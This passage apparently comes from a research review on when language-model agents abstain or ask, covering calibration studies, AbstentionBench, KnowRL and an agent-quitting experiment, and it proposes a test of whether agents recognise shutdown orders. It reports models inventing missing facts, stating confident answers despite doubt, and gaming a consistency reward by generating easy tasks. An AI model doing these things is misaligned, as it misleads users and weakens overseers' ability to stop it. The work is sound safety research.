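An agent built on a language model can return ⊥ in words, by saying that it isn't sure and asking. The probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text also provide confidence scores. Plaut and collaborators tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models tuned for chat were poorly calibrated at every level of ability, but their more confident answers were more likely to be right, and this relation was stronger in more capable models. Plaut concludes that tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. A designer could therefore still use a confidence threshold, set on labelled questions of the same kind.

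All of those questions had a right answer among the options. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that models should not answer directly, drawn from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information. One question is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Three of the datasets come from popular maths and science tests, with everything but the final question deleted. A smaller language model classified each response as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human judgements on 88% of a sample.

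The scores for 20 models ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to near zero on a medical set with missing details. Larger Llama models were hardly better than small ones. Two models tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, even on maths. They often invented the missing facts. They expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave definite final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in the models it examined, which could internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often failed to abstain.

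These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the newest models do, but the suspected cause, training that rewards correct answers, may persist. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one open model through its stages of training. Abstention generally improved during the early stages of tuning, except on questions with missing context, and got worse when training began to reward verifiably correct answers. Such a reward gives a model no reason to say that a question has no correct answer. A system prompt that described when not to answer raised abstention without many needless refusals, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

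The FreshQA dataset includes questions about facts that have changed since a model's training data ended, which makes them similar to an order whose meaning has changed. These questions look like any other factual question, and a model may have learned an answer that used to be right. On this dataset, models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to be worse at abstaining.

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to train models to recognise their own limits without using labelled data. A model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible, then judges each task eight times. Its reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority. After 30 rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score for consistency between the tasks it generated and its later judgements of them rose from 33.6% to 43.0%. On 1,000 questions from an outside benchmark, its F1 score,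 which penalises both missed and needless abstentions, rose from 56.1% to 63.1%. The paper reports these as gains of 28% and 12%, which are relative to the starting scores. A similar-sized Qwen model also improved, but the paper compared the trained models only with their untrained versions.

The outside benchmark suggests that the model learned something beyond consistency. But the reward measures only agreement, so eight judgements of "no order" in 001 would earn the full reward whether or not they were correct. Kale and Dhami had to add filters because they found that models began to invent tasks that were easy to agree on.

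Plaut describes an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) on whether language models acting as agents will stop in the middle of a task. It covered 12 models and 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as email or a web browser. Another language model rated each run for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the agents to quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or if they needed more information, raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment didn't test agents that were told to be safe but not given the option to quit, so Plaut can't say how much of the gain came from quitting.

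### A test on shutdown states

None of these experiments measures whether an agent asks when it is unsure whether someone has ordered it to stop. AbstentionBench has no dataset centred on stop signals, and Schlatter and colleagues gave their shutdown orders in plain words, so the evidence about shutdown concepts is indirect. A direct test is quite feasible, and the failures above suggest how to build it.

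The test should hold out entire kinds of shutdown order, because if revocations appear in both the training data and the test, the agent only has to recognise revocations. Designers could train it on button presses and signed messages, test it on revocations and spoken orders, and then rotate which kinds are held out. Each held-out order needs a similar input that isn't a shutdown order for this agent, such as the same sentence in a web page it is reading, or an order meant for another machine. Several operators should label every state independently, and where they disagree, the right answer is ⊥ ("I don't know").

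The results should list missed orders, false orders and needless questions separately, because a single accuracy figure would hide the rare missed orders. Designers should fix the threshold before they see any held-out kind, and compare each method with random asking at the same rate. If an agent asks about 1% of ordinary states, random asking would catch 1% of the unusual orders, so a method that catches 2% has achieved little. A question should count as a missed order if it comes after the agent's next consequential action, since CoinRun agents often asked after they had passed the coin. For language models, the score should depend on what the agent does, since a model can express doubt in its reasoning and then carry on.

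The test also needs to change how events are represented to the agent. The designers could replay the same events after an upgrade that merges two features, drops one, or replaces a table of readings with raw logs. Because the events and their true labels stay the same, any change in the agent's answers must come from the new representation. A separate set of cases should keep the input identical but change who has authority, once with a notice to the agent and once without. No method that relies on the input alone can pass the version without a notice, so including those cases in the main score would obscure the differences between methods.

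The number of kinds of state tested matters more than the number of states. An agent that catches 300 differently worded revocations has shown little about whether it would catch one sent through a new channel that operators might use. If it handles 20 held-out kinds without a failure, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate across kinds is still 14%. Even that figure assumes that the 20 are a random sample of the kinds it will meet, which is unlikely.
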